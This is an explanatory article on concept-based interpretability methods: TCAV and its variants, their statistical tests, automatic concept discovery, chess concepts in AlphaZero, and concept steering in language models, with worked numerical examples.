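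On 5,000 ImageNet photos and four ordinary networks, the simplest version produced almost the same heatmaps as Grad-CAM, with a mean squared difference below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Piland and colleagues present this as an advantage because the new method can replace Grad-CAM without changing normal results. The similarity also suggests that evidence shared equally by all 1,000 classes has little effect on the heatmaps of ordinary networks, so the distortion that Lerma and Lucas produced may be rare in practice.

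Subtracting the average score hardly removes evidence that "zebra" shares with only a few similar classes, such as hooves, because "horse" is just one of its 999 competitors. Subtracting the highest competing score changed the maps far more, with a mean squared difference of 0.03 to 0.09. An analyst who wants to know why a network chose "zebra" over "horse" should therefore compare those two scores directly.

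## How does TCAV measure the influence of a named concept?

Even with a heatmap for the difference between two classes, the viewer has to guess which property of the bright area mattered. With TCAV, the analyst names a property, then measures how sensitive the class score is to it.

### From example pictures to a score

The concept pictures don't have to come from the network's training data, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its classes. For one experiment, Kim and colleagues collected just 30 pictures per concept with an image search engine. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) tested different numbers of pictures on three networks and recommend at least 60. Random negatives are easy to collect in large numbers.

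The analyst records one layer's activations for both sets, which turns each picture $x$ into a vector $a(x)$, and then fits the linear classifier to these vectors. The original software uses a linear support vector machine (SVM) by default, according to Wenkmann and Garreau's *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2026). An SVM looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the groups. The software also offers logistic regression, another standard linear classifier.

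The analyst has to test the classifier on pictures it was not fitted to. A layer may have 100,352 activations while the analyst has only 100 pictures, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of 100 points. High accuracy on the fitted pictures is therefore weak evidence that the layer represents the concept. If accuracy on new pictures is close to chance, the layer probably does not represent the concept as a direction, and a CAV from that layer is not worth using.

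The CAV $v$ is the boundary's normal on the concept side, scaled to a length of 1. In symbols, the conceptual sensitivity of a photo is

$$s(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{S_c(a(x)+\epsilon v)-S_c(a(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla S_c(a(x))\cdot v$$

The dot product on the right makes this easy to compute. One backward pass per photo gives the gradient, and the analyst can reuse it for every concept she tests in that layer.

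For the class's photos $X_c$, the TCAV score is then

$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_c : s(x)>0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

Suppose a layer has two activations, the CAV for "striped" is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the analyst has four zebra photos:

| Photo | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |
| 4 | (2, 0.5) | 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 |

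Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

### What the count leaves out

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. The second photo's sensitivity of 0.2 counts as much as the fourth's 1.6, although the zebra score rises eight times as fast in the fourth. Sensitivities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and −5 would also give a score of 0.75, even though the concept's average effect would be strongly negative.

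A score near 0 usually means that the concept lowers the class score in nearly every photo, so such a score can indicate a strong influence. A score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect on the class score. The concept may barely affect it, or may strongly raise it in half the photos and strongly lower it in the other half.

If only a linear step follows the chosen layer, the TCAV score must be 0 or 1. The class score is then $S_c=w\cdot a+b$, whose gradient is $w$ for every photo, so all photos have the same sensitivity, $w\cdot v$. With $w=(1,-1)$ and the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$, the sensitivity is −0.2 and the TCAV score is 0. Rotating the CAV by about 16 degrees, to $(0.8, 0.6)$, changes the sensitivity to 0.2 and the TCAV score to 1.

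This applies to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, because average pooling and the final layer are both linear. At this layer, Grad-CAM matches the calculation of the class score exactly, but a TCAV score contains no information about differences between photos. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), Pfau, Young and colleagues observed that the scores of a related method moved steadily towards the extremes in layers closer to the output. They also attributed this to the rest of the network becoming increasingly linear. A TCAV score of 1 in a late layer is therefore weaker evidence of a strong influence than it appears.

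Like Grad-CAM, TCAV explains the raw class score, so a concept can have a high TCAV score for both "zebra" and "horse" without affecting the choice between them. For both methods, the remedy is to take the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.

### The significance test

Any set of pictures produces a CAV, and any CAV produces a TCAV score, even if the pictures have nothing in common. To guard against meaningless results, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with the same concept pictures but a fresh set of random negatives each time. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average of the $n$ scores, $\bar T$, differs from 0.5:

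$$t=\frac{\bar T-0.5}{\sigma_T/\sqrt n}$$

Here $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The comparison value is 0.5 because a random direction is as likely as its opposite. If a direction raises the class score in 80% of the photos, its opposite raises it in the other 20%, ignoring photos with a sensitivity of exactly zero. The average TCAV score over many random directions is therefore about 0.5.

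Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance limit by the number of hypotheses, because every additional test is another chance of a false alarm. They divide by two, which would turn a limit of 0.05 into 0.025. By the same logic, someone who tests ten concepts in each of five layers should divide by 50. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, "dotted" had a misleadingly high score for "zebra" in one layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, but did not pass the test.

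A concept can pass the test even if its influence is small. If 500 runs have an average score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, $t$ is about 4.5 and the result is highly significant, although 0.52 is barely above 0.5, the score that indicates no consistent effect.

The test also accounts only for chance in the choice of negatives, which change from run to run while the concept pictures stay the same. If the analyst used 50 arbitrary pictures as her "concept", all 500 CAVs would point away from the negatives and towards those same 50 pictures. Their scores could easily agree with each other and differ from 0.5, and the test would then count a meaningless concept as significant.

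Pfau and colleagues found that this can be a serious problem. They tested GoogLeNet on classes paired with concepts that seemed irrelevant, such as textures for "great white shark" and colours for "apron". TCAV with the t-test reported a significant influence every time, even after correction for multiple tests. Some of these results may be real, since the network might use colour to recognise aprons. But a test that finds every concept significant can't help an analyst decide which ones matter.

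They propose a permutation test instead. It shuffles the labels of the example pictures, so that concept and non-concept pictures are mixed at random, and fits a CAV to each shuffled set. The p-value is the share of these meaningless CAVs whose scores $T_i$ are at least as far from 0.5 as the real score $T$:

$$p=\frac{|\{i : |T_i-0.5|\ge|T-0.5|\}|}{\text{number of shuffled sets}}$$

This test compares the concept's score with the full distribution of scores from the shuffled sets, not just their average. In the linear case, where every CAV scores 0 or 1, every shuffled set's score is as far from 0.5 as the real set's score, so the p-value is 1 and no concept can pass.

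Pfau and colleagues combined the permutation test with RCAV, their own concept score. For textures and sharks, this lowered the false positive rate to 13% before correction and 0% after. The permutation test with the original TCAV sensitivities still gave 60% before correction, while RCAV with the old t-test gave 93%. Changing the test therefore made the larger difference, but neither change was enough by itself.

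For a fixed supply of random pictures, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend doing many runs and using a modest number as negatives in each, because the variance of the average score is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Adding negatives to a single run makes the CAV more stable but often does little for the TCAV score, since a photo's sensitivity can still change sign if it is near zero.

### Relative CAVs

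CAVs for related concepts often point in similar directions. For example, pictures of striped and dotted fabric both show a repeating pattern that sets them apart from random photos. A high score for "striped" may therefore come from the repeating pattern rather than from stripes in particular.

Kim and colleagues deal with this by using one concept as the negative examples for the other. The classifier then separates striped pictures from dotted ones, and the vector normal to its decision boundary is a relative CAV that points from "dotted" to "striped". If meshed is a third texture, the negative examples for "striped" can be both the dotted and the meshed pictures.

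Suppose one activation responds to any repeating pattern and another to long lines. Compared with random pictures, striped pictures raise the two activations by $(4, 3)$ and dotted pictures raise them by $(4, 0)$. If the CAVs point along these differences, they are $(0.8, 0.6)$ for "striped" and $(1, 0)$ for "dotted". The relative CAV points along the difference between striped and dotted pictures, $(0, 3)$, so it is $(0, 1)$. It includes only the activation for long lines, because striped and dotted pictures raise the one for repeating patterns equally.

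If a zebra photo has the gradient $(1, -0.5)$, its sensitivity is 0.5 for "striped" and 1 for "dotted", but −0.5 along the relative CAV. Stripes raise the zebra score in this photo, though less than dots do, so a low relative score does not mean that the concept lowers the class score. The relative score also depends on which concept is used for comparison, so "striped against dotted" and "striped against meshed" can give different results for the same network.

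When there are only two concepts, reversing the comparison reverses the direction of the CAV. If "striped against dotted" has a score of 0.9, "dotted against striped" has a score of 0.1, provided no sensitivity is exactly zero. The second score follows from the first, so it adds no evidence.

### The difference of means

Fitting 500 classifiers takes a long time in large networks. A simpler method, which Visual-TCAV also uses, averages the activations of each group and takes the vector from one average to the other:

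$$v\propto \bar a_{\text{concept}}-\bar a_{\text{negative}}$$

FastCAV subtracts the average of all the pictures instead of the average of the negatives. This gives the same direction, because the overall average lies on the line between the two group averages.

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with SVMs on a range of image classifiers and found that FastCAV was 46.4 times as fast on average. In ResNet-50, FastCAV computed one CAV in 1.1 seconds, while an SVM took 135.4, so 500 runs would take about nine minutes instead of almost 19 hours. FastCAV was also slightly more accurate at telling concept pictures from random ones in that network, at 0.89 against 0.87.

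The two methods do not produce identical CAVs. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network. To explain why they are close, Schmalwasser and colleagues use Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method with the normal

$$v\propto \Sigma^{-1}(\bar a_{\text{concept}}-\bar a_{\text{negative}})$$

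The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the activations vary within each group, so multiplying by its inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to activations that vary a lot. Suppose two activations vary independently, with variances of 1 and 9, and both are on average 3 higher for striped pictures than for random ones. The difference of means is $(3, 3)$, while Fisher's vector is $(3, 0.33)$. If the variation were equal in all directions, the two vectors would be parallel.

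The SVM's normal equals Fisher's vector for the support vectors, the examples that determine the boundary. When a layer has far more activations than there are pictures, most of the pictures are support vectors. Schmalwasser and colleagues admit that the full equivalence rests on strong assumptions, but in their examples the TCAV scores from both methods led to the same conclusions. For the class "ladybug" in GoogLeNet, both methods ranked "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged", and FastCAV's scores usually varied less between runs.

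*ConEx* also uses the difference of means, but it first uses a segmentation model to cut out the part of each picture that shows the concept, such as a beak. Regions that show other concepts serve as negatives. This should keep the background out of the CAV, but the result depends on how well the segmentation model finds the right regions.

### Regions instead of directions

A linear classifier assumes that a flat boundary can separate the concept from everything else. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, show with four animals how this assumption can fail. Suppose a layer with two activations places tigers at $(0, 0)$, zebras at $(1, 1)$, lions at $(1, 0)$ and cows at $(0, 1)$. A straight line can separate any one species from the other three, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the unstriped ones, because the striped animals are at opposite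 corners. The difference of means gives no direction here, because both groups average $(0.5, 0.5)$.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore replace the direction with a region, which can have curved borders and several separate parts. They define it with a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large when two points are close together. The density of a concept at a point $a$ compares its closeness to the $n$ concept examples $a_i^+$ and to the $n$ negative examples $a_i^-$:

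$$\rho(a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\kappa(a,a_i^+)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\kappa(a,a_i^-)$$

The density is positive near tigers and zebras and negative near lions and cows. To define the region, they fit an SVM with the same kind of kernel, so each new picture does not have to be compared with every example. In tests on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, this classifier recognised concepts in new examples substantially better than a linear one, especially in deeper layers.

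A region has no single normal vector, so the scoring has to change too. The TCAR score is the share of a class's images whose activations lie inside the concept region. Unlike TCAV, it does not use the gradient of the class score, so a concept can score high without influencing the prediction. If every zebra photo shows grass and the layer represents grass, "grass" has a TCAR score near 1 for "zebra", even if no later layer uses that information.

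Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR and TCAV by correlating each score with the actual share of a class's images that show the concept. For 112 visual attributes of birds, the correlation was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV, and for the digits it was 1.00 and 0.60. They conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully. This holds if association means how often a concept occurs in a class, but TCAV is meant to measure influence. A class score may depend strongly on a property that few images of the class have, or not depend on one that they all have. The results therefore support using TCAR to check whether a layer represents a concept, but they do not show that it better measures what drives the class score.

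### Graded concepts

Some concepts are a matter of degree. A pathologist looks at how large the nuclei in a tissue sample are, so dividing the samples into those with and without "large nuclei" would discard information. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replace the classifier with a linear regression. They measured the nuclei in 300 images of breast tissue and looked for the vector $v$ that best predicts the measurement $m_j$ of each image from its activations:

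$$m_j\approx v\cdot a(x_j)$$

For nuclear area, this vector points towards larger nuclei. The sensitivity is again the dot product of the vector with the gradient, here of the network's estimated probability of a tumour. This method needs no negative examples, but someone has to supply a measurement for every picture.

The quality of the fit takes over the role of the classifier's accuracy. Graziani and colleagues use the coefficient of determination $R^2$, the share of the variation in the measurements that the regression explains. They combine it with the mean $\hat\mu$ and the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the sensitivities to give a new score:

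$$Br=R^2\times\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

Dividing the scores for several concepts by the largest absolute value among them puts them all between −1 and 1. A negative score means that more of the concept lowers the tumour probability. The sensitivities in the zebra example, 0.6, 0.2, −0.5 and 1.6, have a mean of 0.475 and a standard deviation of 0.76. With an $R^2$ of 0.8, the score before scaling is 0.5.

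Graziani and colleagues introduced this score partly because TCAV does not take the magnitude of the sensitivities into account. Br does so only partly, because it measures how consistent the effect is rather than how large. If all four sensitivities were ten times smaller, the mean and standard deviation would be too, and the score would stay at 0.5. Br is also undefined when every image has the same sensitivity, because the standard deviation is then zero.

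The main advantage of the Br score is that poorly fitted concepts receive low scores. The fit for the Euler coefficient of the nuclei was very unstable, which suggested that its concept vectors were close to random. Over 30 repetitions, its TCAV score still differed from 0.5 (p = 0.01), while its Br score was not significantly different from zero.

### Keeping the size of the effect

The simplest way to keep the size of the effects is to average the sensitivities. In the zebra example the average is 0.475, and it would fall to 0.0475 if all the effects were ten times weaker. But the average has no fixed range and depends on the scale of the layer's activations, so comparing averages between two layers or networks may not mean much.

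*ConEx* divides each sensitivity by the length of its gradient, which gives the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the CAV, and then averages the cosines. For the four zebra photos, the cosines are 0.60, 0.14, −0.45 and 0.78, and their average is 0.27. The average always lies between −1 and 1. It reflects how closely the gradients align with the concept, but not how steeply the class score rises.

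Pfau and colleagues replace the gradient with an actual step. RCAV moves the activations a distance $\alpha$ along the CAV, runs the rest of the network again and records the change in the class probability $P_c$:

$$r(x)=P_c(a(x)+\alpha v)-P_c(a(x))$$

Suppose a zebra photo has a sensitivity of 0.2. For a step of length 10, the gradient predicts that the class score will rise by 2, but later layers may limit the actual rise to 0.5 or make the score fall. RCAV includes these effects. But it measures a probability, so its result can also be positive when the step lowers the score for "horse" without raising the score for "zebra".

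To test RCAV, Pfau and colleagues trained a network on tissue images in which they had increased the contrast of the cancerous samples, so that contrast became a shortcut for identifying cancer. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and measured how much the prediction moved. Using an early layer, RCAV correctly identified the more sensitive of two images in 92% of pairs, while TCAV's sensitivities did so in 45%, which is no better than guessing. In three later layers, TCAV improved to between 68% and 70%, but RCAV was still more accurate, at 83% to 91%.

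This advantage may come partly from measuring the probability, which the contrast test also measures. The larger step may not be the main reason, because in the early layer RCAV still ordered 81% of the pairs correctly with a step of only 0.1, where the gradient should usually be a good approximation.

For a whole class, Pfau and colleagues again count signs. Their score is the share of photos for which the step does not lower the probability, minus 0.5, so an increase of 0.001 counts as much as an increase of 0.1. To find out how strongly a concept affects a class, an analyst has to look at the individual values of $r(x)$ or average them.

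## What has TCAV shown about the concepts networks use?

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two networks from the mid-2010s. Some of the scores matched common sense, while others showed an unintended influence of gender or race. Researchers have since used concept vectors on chess programs and language models. Many of these later studies show only that a network represents a concept, not that the concept affects its output.

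### The first results

Kim and colleagues tested colours, textures, objects, genders and racial groups, taking their example pictures from labelled collections or an image search engine. They computed scores for every layer of GoogLeNet and for the last three layers of Inception V3.

The concept "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. These tests used relative CAVs, so the fire engine result means that moving the activations towards red, and away from the other colours tested, raised the class score in most photos.

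For "dumbbell", the class tested with only 30 pictures per concept, TCAV measured "arms" as more important than the other concepts. Earlier researchers had already suspected this shortcut because a picture they generated to activate a network's dumbbell neuron showed a dumbbell with an arm holding it.

The networks had no classes for gender or race, but they were sensitive to both. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial concept was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball", which agreed with an earlier qualitative study of the same bias. The bias probably comes from the training photos, in which most people wearing aprons may be women and most ping-pong players may be of one race. The scores do not measure how much harm the bias does. A TCAV score measures how often a concept raises the class score, so a network with a high score for "female" could still recognise aprons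 on men almost as well as on women. To find out, someone would have to compare the network's error rates for men and women.

The racial concept had a stronger signal in layers closer to the output, whereas "striped" already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers. Kim and colleagues interpret scores near the output as showing a more direct influence on the prediction. However, the racial concept's signal may be stronger there partly because TCAV scores generally tend towards 0 or 1 in late layers.

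All the reported concepts passed the t-test, but this adds little support for the results because seemingly irrelevant concepts also pass it on GoogLeNet. The dumbbell and ping-pong results are more convincing than the others because separate evidence supports them.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the CAVs matched their names. They sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes. This fits the name, but it also suggests that the CAV captures a good deal about clothing, so a high score for "CEO" might be due to suits. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties. Pictures generated to activate the CAVs for knitted fabric and for two dog breeds also looked like the named concepts.

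In a small experiment with adversarial images, Kim and colleagues made a network classify random noise as a zebra with 100% confidence, and a slightly altered photo of something else as a zebra with 99% confidence. The TCAV scores for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebras. Kim and colleagues suggest that unusual TCAV scores could warn of an attack, although they concede that this may not be enough for a defence.

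### What a layer contains and what the network uses

Kim and colleagues also compared, across layers, how accurately the classifier behind each CAV recognised its concept in new pictures. For simple concepts such as colours, accuracy was high throughout the network, while for objects and people it rose in the later layers. This fits the usual account of image classifiers, in which early layers detect edges and colours and later layers combine them into objects. A linear classifier can miss a concept that the layer contains, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on what is there.

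High accuracy does not show that the network uses the concept. Suppose a layer has two activations, the first high for stripes and the second high for grass, and the zebra score is $S=3a_1$. A linear classifier can detect grass perfectly with the CAV $v=(0,1)$. But the gradient of the zebra score is $(3,0)$, so the conceptual sensitivity is

$$\nabla S\cdot v = 3\times 0+0\times 1=0$$

The layer contains information about grass, but the zebra score does not depend on it. TCAV can detect this because, unlike the classifier's accuracy, it uses the gradient.

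The same thing happens in trained networks. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) studied probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, in models that process sentences. In its controlled tests, probes could recover a property with high accuracy even when the model's task did not require it. The paper also considers suppressing the information. If the model still performs as well, it did not need the property, but a drop in performance does not prove that the property was important.

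### Captions as a known shortcut

Nobody knows which concepts most networks use, so there is nothing to check their TCAV scores against. Kim and colleagues built a test case where they could estimate which concepts a network used. They wrote a caption at the bottom of each picture of a zebra, cab or cucumber, so a network could learn to classify the picture from the image, the caption, or both.

They varied how reliable the captions were. With probability $p$, they replaced the correct caption with a random word. At $p=0$, every picture of a cab had "cab" written on it, so a network could classify every picture from its caption alone. At $p=0.3$, about three in ten pictures had a word such as "rabbit" instead. At $p=1$, the captions were useless. They trained four networks, each with a different $p$.

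The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions, where it should do well only if it had learned to rely on the rest of the picture. To compute the TCAV scores, they fitted one CAV to pictures of each class and another to its captions, with all the pixels outside the captions shuffled at random.

The networks classified cabs well without captions at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. The scores therefore followed the networks' accuracy without captions in both classes.

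This is stronger evidence than the zebra result because the comparison does not depend on what seems plausible to a person. But it covers only four networks, and the test was made easier by fitting the picture's CAV to photos of the class itself, which is a much broader target than a single property such as "striped". The check is also only approximate, because a network that uses both the picture and the caption could still do well without captions. High accuracy therefore shows that the picture is sufficient, but does not rule out that the caption had an influence.

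Kim and colleagues then tested whether people could get the same information from heatmaps. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and used the networks trained with $p=0$ and $p=1$. Each worker saw heatmaps from one network and did six tasks, which covered the three classes and two heatmap methods. In each task, the worker looked at four pictures with their heatmaps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on a 10-point scale, and rated their own confidence on a 5-point scale.

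The heatmaps correctly conveyed whether the picture or the caption was more important in only 52% of cases, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference or chose the wrong one. For cabs with reliable captions, they thought the caption mattered more, although the network relied mainly on the picture. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one of the two heatmap methods conveyed the correct answer, the other did not.

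The two methods were integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many slightly noisy copies of a picture. Both produce pixel-level maps, so the 52% is not direct evidence about Grad-CAM. The study shows that people could not read the answer from these heatmaps. None of the workers saw TCAV scores, so there is no evidence from this study that they would have understood those better.

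### Signs of eye disease

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV, with advice from a doctor, to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from photos of the retina. This eye disease can cause blindness, and its grades run from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (the most severe). Doctors base the grade on visible signs, including microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and the scars left by laser treatment.

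At level 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. At level 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher level also had a relatively high score. This was consistent with a known fault of the network, which often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight at level 1.

A high TCAV score at level 1 means that the sign raises the network's score for level 1, so the sign would push a case up to level 2 only if it raised the level 2 score more. The gradient of the difference between the two class scores could test this. The result does suggest that the network fails to treat the sign as evidence against level 1, which is useful for a doctor to know. Kim and colleagues did not change the network and check whether its grading improved, so they did not establish the cause of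 the errors.

### Concepts found automatically

In all of these experiments, someone had to think of the concept first. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which finds candidate concepts in the pictures of a class and ranks them by TCAV score.

ACE starts with about 50 pictures of the class and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. The small pieces capture textures, and the larger ones capture parts and whole objects. ACE enlarges each piece to the size of a normal picture, runs it through the network and records the activations of a late layer. It then groups pieces with similar activations and removes the outliers from each group. Each group provides the example pictures for one CAV.

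In Inception V3, the lettering on a police van was important for the class "police van", but the asphalt under it was not. For "carousel", the lights were more important than the seats. For "basketball", the players' jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training photos for this class and found a jersey in 48. Finding concepts automatically is an advantage over the original method, because an analyst with a list of obvious concepts might never have tested jerseys.

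The groups made sense to people. Thirty participants picked the odd one out among six pictures, and they were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. When they described a group in one word, 56% on average chose the same word or a synonym. People can therefore easily disagree about what a group shows, and it is people looking at the pieces who supply names such as "jersey".

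Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the highly ranked concepts affected the output by adding or removing the pieces of 1,000 ImageNet photos that belonged to each concept. With only the top five concepts, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy. Without them, it misclassified more than 80% of the photos it had classified correctly before. As in the deletion tests for heatmaps, some of these errors may come from the damage to the photos.

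In another experiment, researchers scattered pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes tested, the network classified more than 80% of these pictures correctly. For more than half of the classes, it was right over 40% of the time, when chance is 0.1%. It could recognize the zebra class from pieces of skin without the animal's shape, and the basketball class from jerseys without a ball. A TCAV score alone could not have shown this, because it measures how a tiny change toward a concept affects the network's output for photos that already belong to the class.

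ACE's concepts depend on how it segments the images, and *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) warns that the segments may bias the explanations. ACE also cannot find a property that does not fit in one connected segment, such as the distance between two objects. The choice of classifier for the CAVs seems to matter less. Schmalwasser and colleagues reran ACE with FastCAV and with SVMs, and in their main example, the most prominent concepts had similar TCAV scores of 0.78 and 0.73.

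### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Its network estimates the likely result of a position and proposes moves, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether the network had still learned to represent human chess concepts.

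They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation function contains explicit formulas for things like king safety and piece mobility. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops. For each concept, they fitted a linear model to the activations of each layer at many points in training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. This showed which concepts could be read out, from which layers, and when in training.

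Many concepts became readable, often from about 32,000 training steps onwards. After 64,000 steps, activations in the tenth and later layers predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with an $R^2$ above 0.75. The network also represented whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which became easier to read in later layers. Other concepts, such as threats in general, were easiest to read in an early layer and then became much harder to read, so an analyst who examined only the last layer would miss them. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network uses these concepts for intermediate calculations and then discards them or stores them in a more complicated form.

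In the 12 positions where the linear model most overrated White's chances compared with Stockfish, White could capture Black's queen. Many of these positions were in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's search continues until such an exchange is over, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for the capture.

McGrath and colleagues adopted the linear models behind CAVs but not the gradient of the output, so none of these results measure sensitivity. They state that their method can show correlation but not causation. The network might represent something that usually accompanies king safety rather than king safety itself. They also predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the result from the concept values, and found that material mattered most early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. This describes how the output varies with the concepts, but not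 whether the network uses them.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did test for influence. They moved AlphaZero's activations $z$ towards a concept vector $v$ and checked whether its choice of move changed:

$$\tilde z=(1-\alpha)z+\alpha\beta\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}v$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the change. The test used chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions per theme. Moving the activations towards a theme's vector could make AlphaZero solve more of that theme's puzzles. The formula also shrinks the original activations, which might affect the moves by itself, but shrinking alone would not explain why the vectors that best identified their theme in new positions produced the largest improvements.

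The study mainly aimed to find concepts that human players do not know. For each candidate, Schut and colleagues looked for a vector that separated the line of play AlphaZero preferred from the lines it rejected. They kept only concepts that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because human games could represent them just as well as AlphaZero's games could.

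Four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each grandmaster attempted only 12 to 16 puzzles per round, and their combined total rose from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. There was no control group, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, but they may also have become better at guessing what AlphaZero would play. The puzzle test with shifted activations used themes that people had already named, so it supports the general method more than it supports any of the new concepts.

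### Concept vectors in language models

Language models process text in small units called tokens, and each layer produces a vector of activations for every token. Researchers can therefore find a concept vector from example texts much as they do from pictures. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early use of TCAV on text. As expected, the concept "positive adjectives" had a lower TCAV score than a neutral concept for sentences with negative sentiment.

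More recent studies mostly replace the gradient with steering, which means adding the concept vector to the activations as the model generates text and observing how the text changes. Like RCAV, steering actually moves the activations along the vector, so it tests the vector's influence on the output.

Steering has worked for a broad range of concepts. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) used it to make models answer an English question in Mandarin and rewrite a Python program in JavaScript. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered a model along a direction that predicted whether its answers were correct, and compared this with two control directions on 617 new questions. Going from the strongest push one way to the strongest the other way changed the result by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed it by −0.8 points and a perpendicular one by −0.3, and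 neither change was significant. Without such controls, it is hard to tell whether a change comes from the concept or from disturbing the model.

In other cases, a concept was easy to read out but steering had no reliable effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied a finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks after a paper loss than after a settled one. They found a direction in Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, that distinguished paper outcomes from settled ones, even in new texts. They then steered the model along this direction as it chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Steering towards "settled" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, but steering the other way also raised it, by 12 francs, and the median change was zero every time.

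But a failed attempt to steer a model is weak evidence that it doesn't use a concept. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports hundreds of concepts that seemed impossible to steer until the researchers slightly changed which tokens and layers they used to find the vector. Walsh and Barkett's result therefore applies to the direction and layer they tested, and another vector for the same concept might have worked. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model answer correctly more often. All of them changed the output, but none consistently improved it.

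One reason for such failures may be that the best direction for reading a concept is not the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a range of vectors between Fisher's linear discriminant and the difference of means:

$$v_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\bar a_{\text{concept}}-\bar a_{\text{negative}})$$

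The matrix $\Sigma$ again describes the variation within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is zero, the formula gives Fisher's vector. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction of the result approaches that of the difference of means. In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 9, the difference of means was $(3, 3)$ and Fisher's vector was $(3, 0.33)$. With $\lambda=7$, the vector points along $(2, 1)$, between the two.

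Sadeghi and Becker compared vectors for reading and steering truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the vector that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the vector that read the concept best. They compared all the vectors at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so no vector could do better just because it was applied more strongly. A vector that reads a concept well avoids noisy activations, but the concept may still change those activations, and later layers may respond to them.

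The original TCAV uses the normal of a classifier as its CAV, so the direction is chosen for reading the concept from activations. The result suggests that a CAV based on the difference of means might measure influence better. However, Sadeghi and Becker did not test image classifiers, and their vectors come from a formula rather than from a trained classifier such as an SVM.

They also found that a vector's effect depends on the input, which a single average would hide. Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but only 2 to 5 points more often on questions where they kept giving the same wrong answer.

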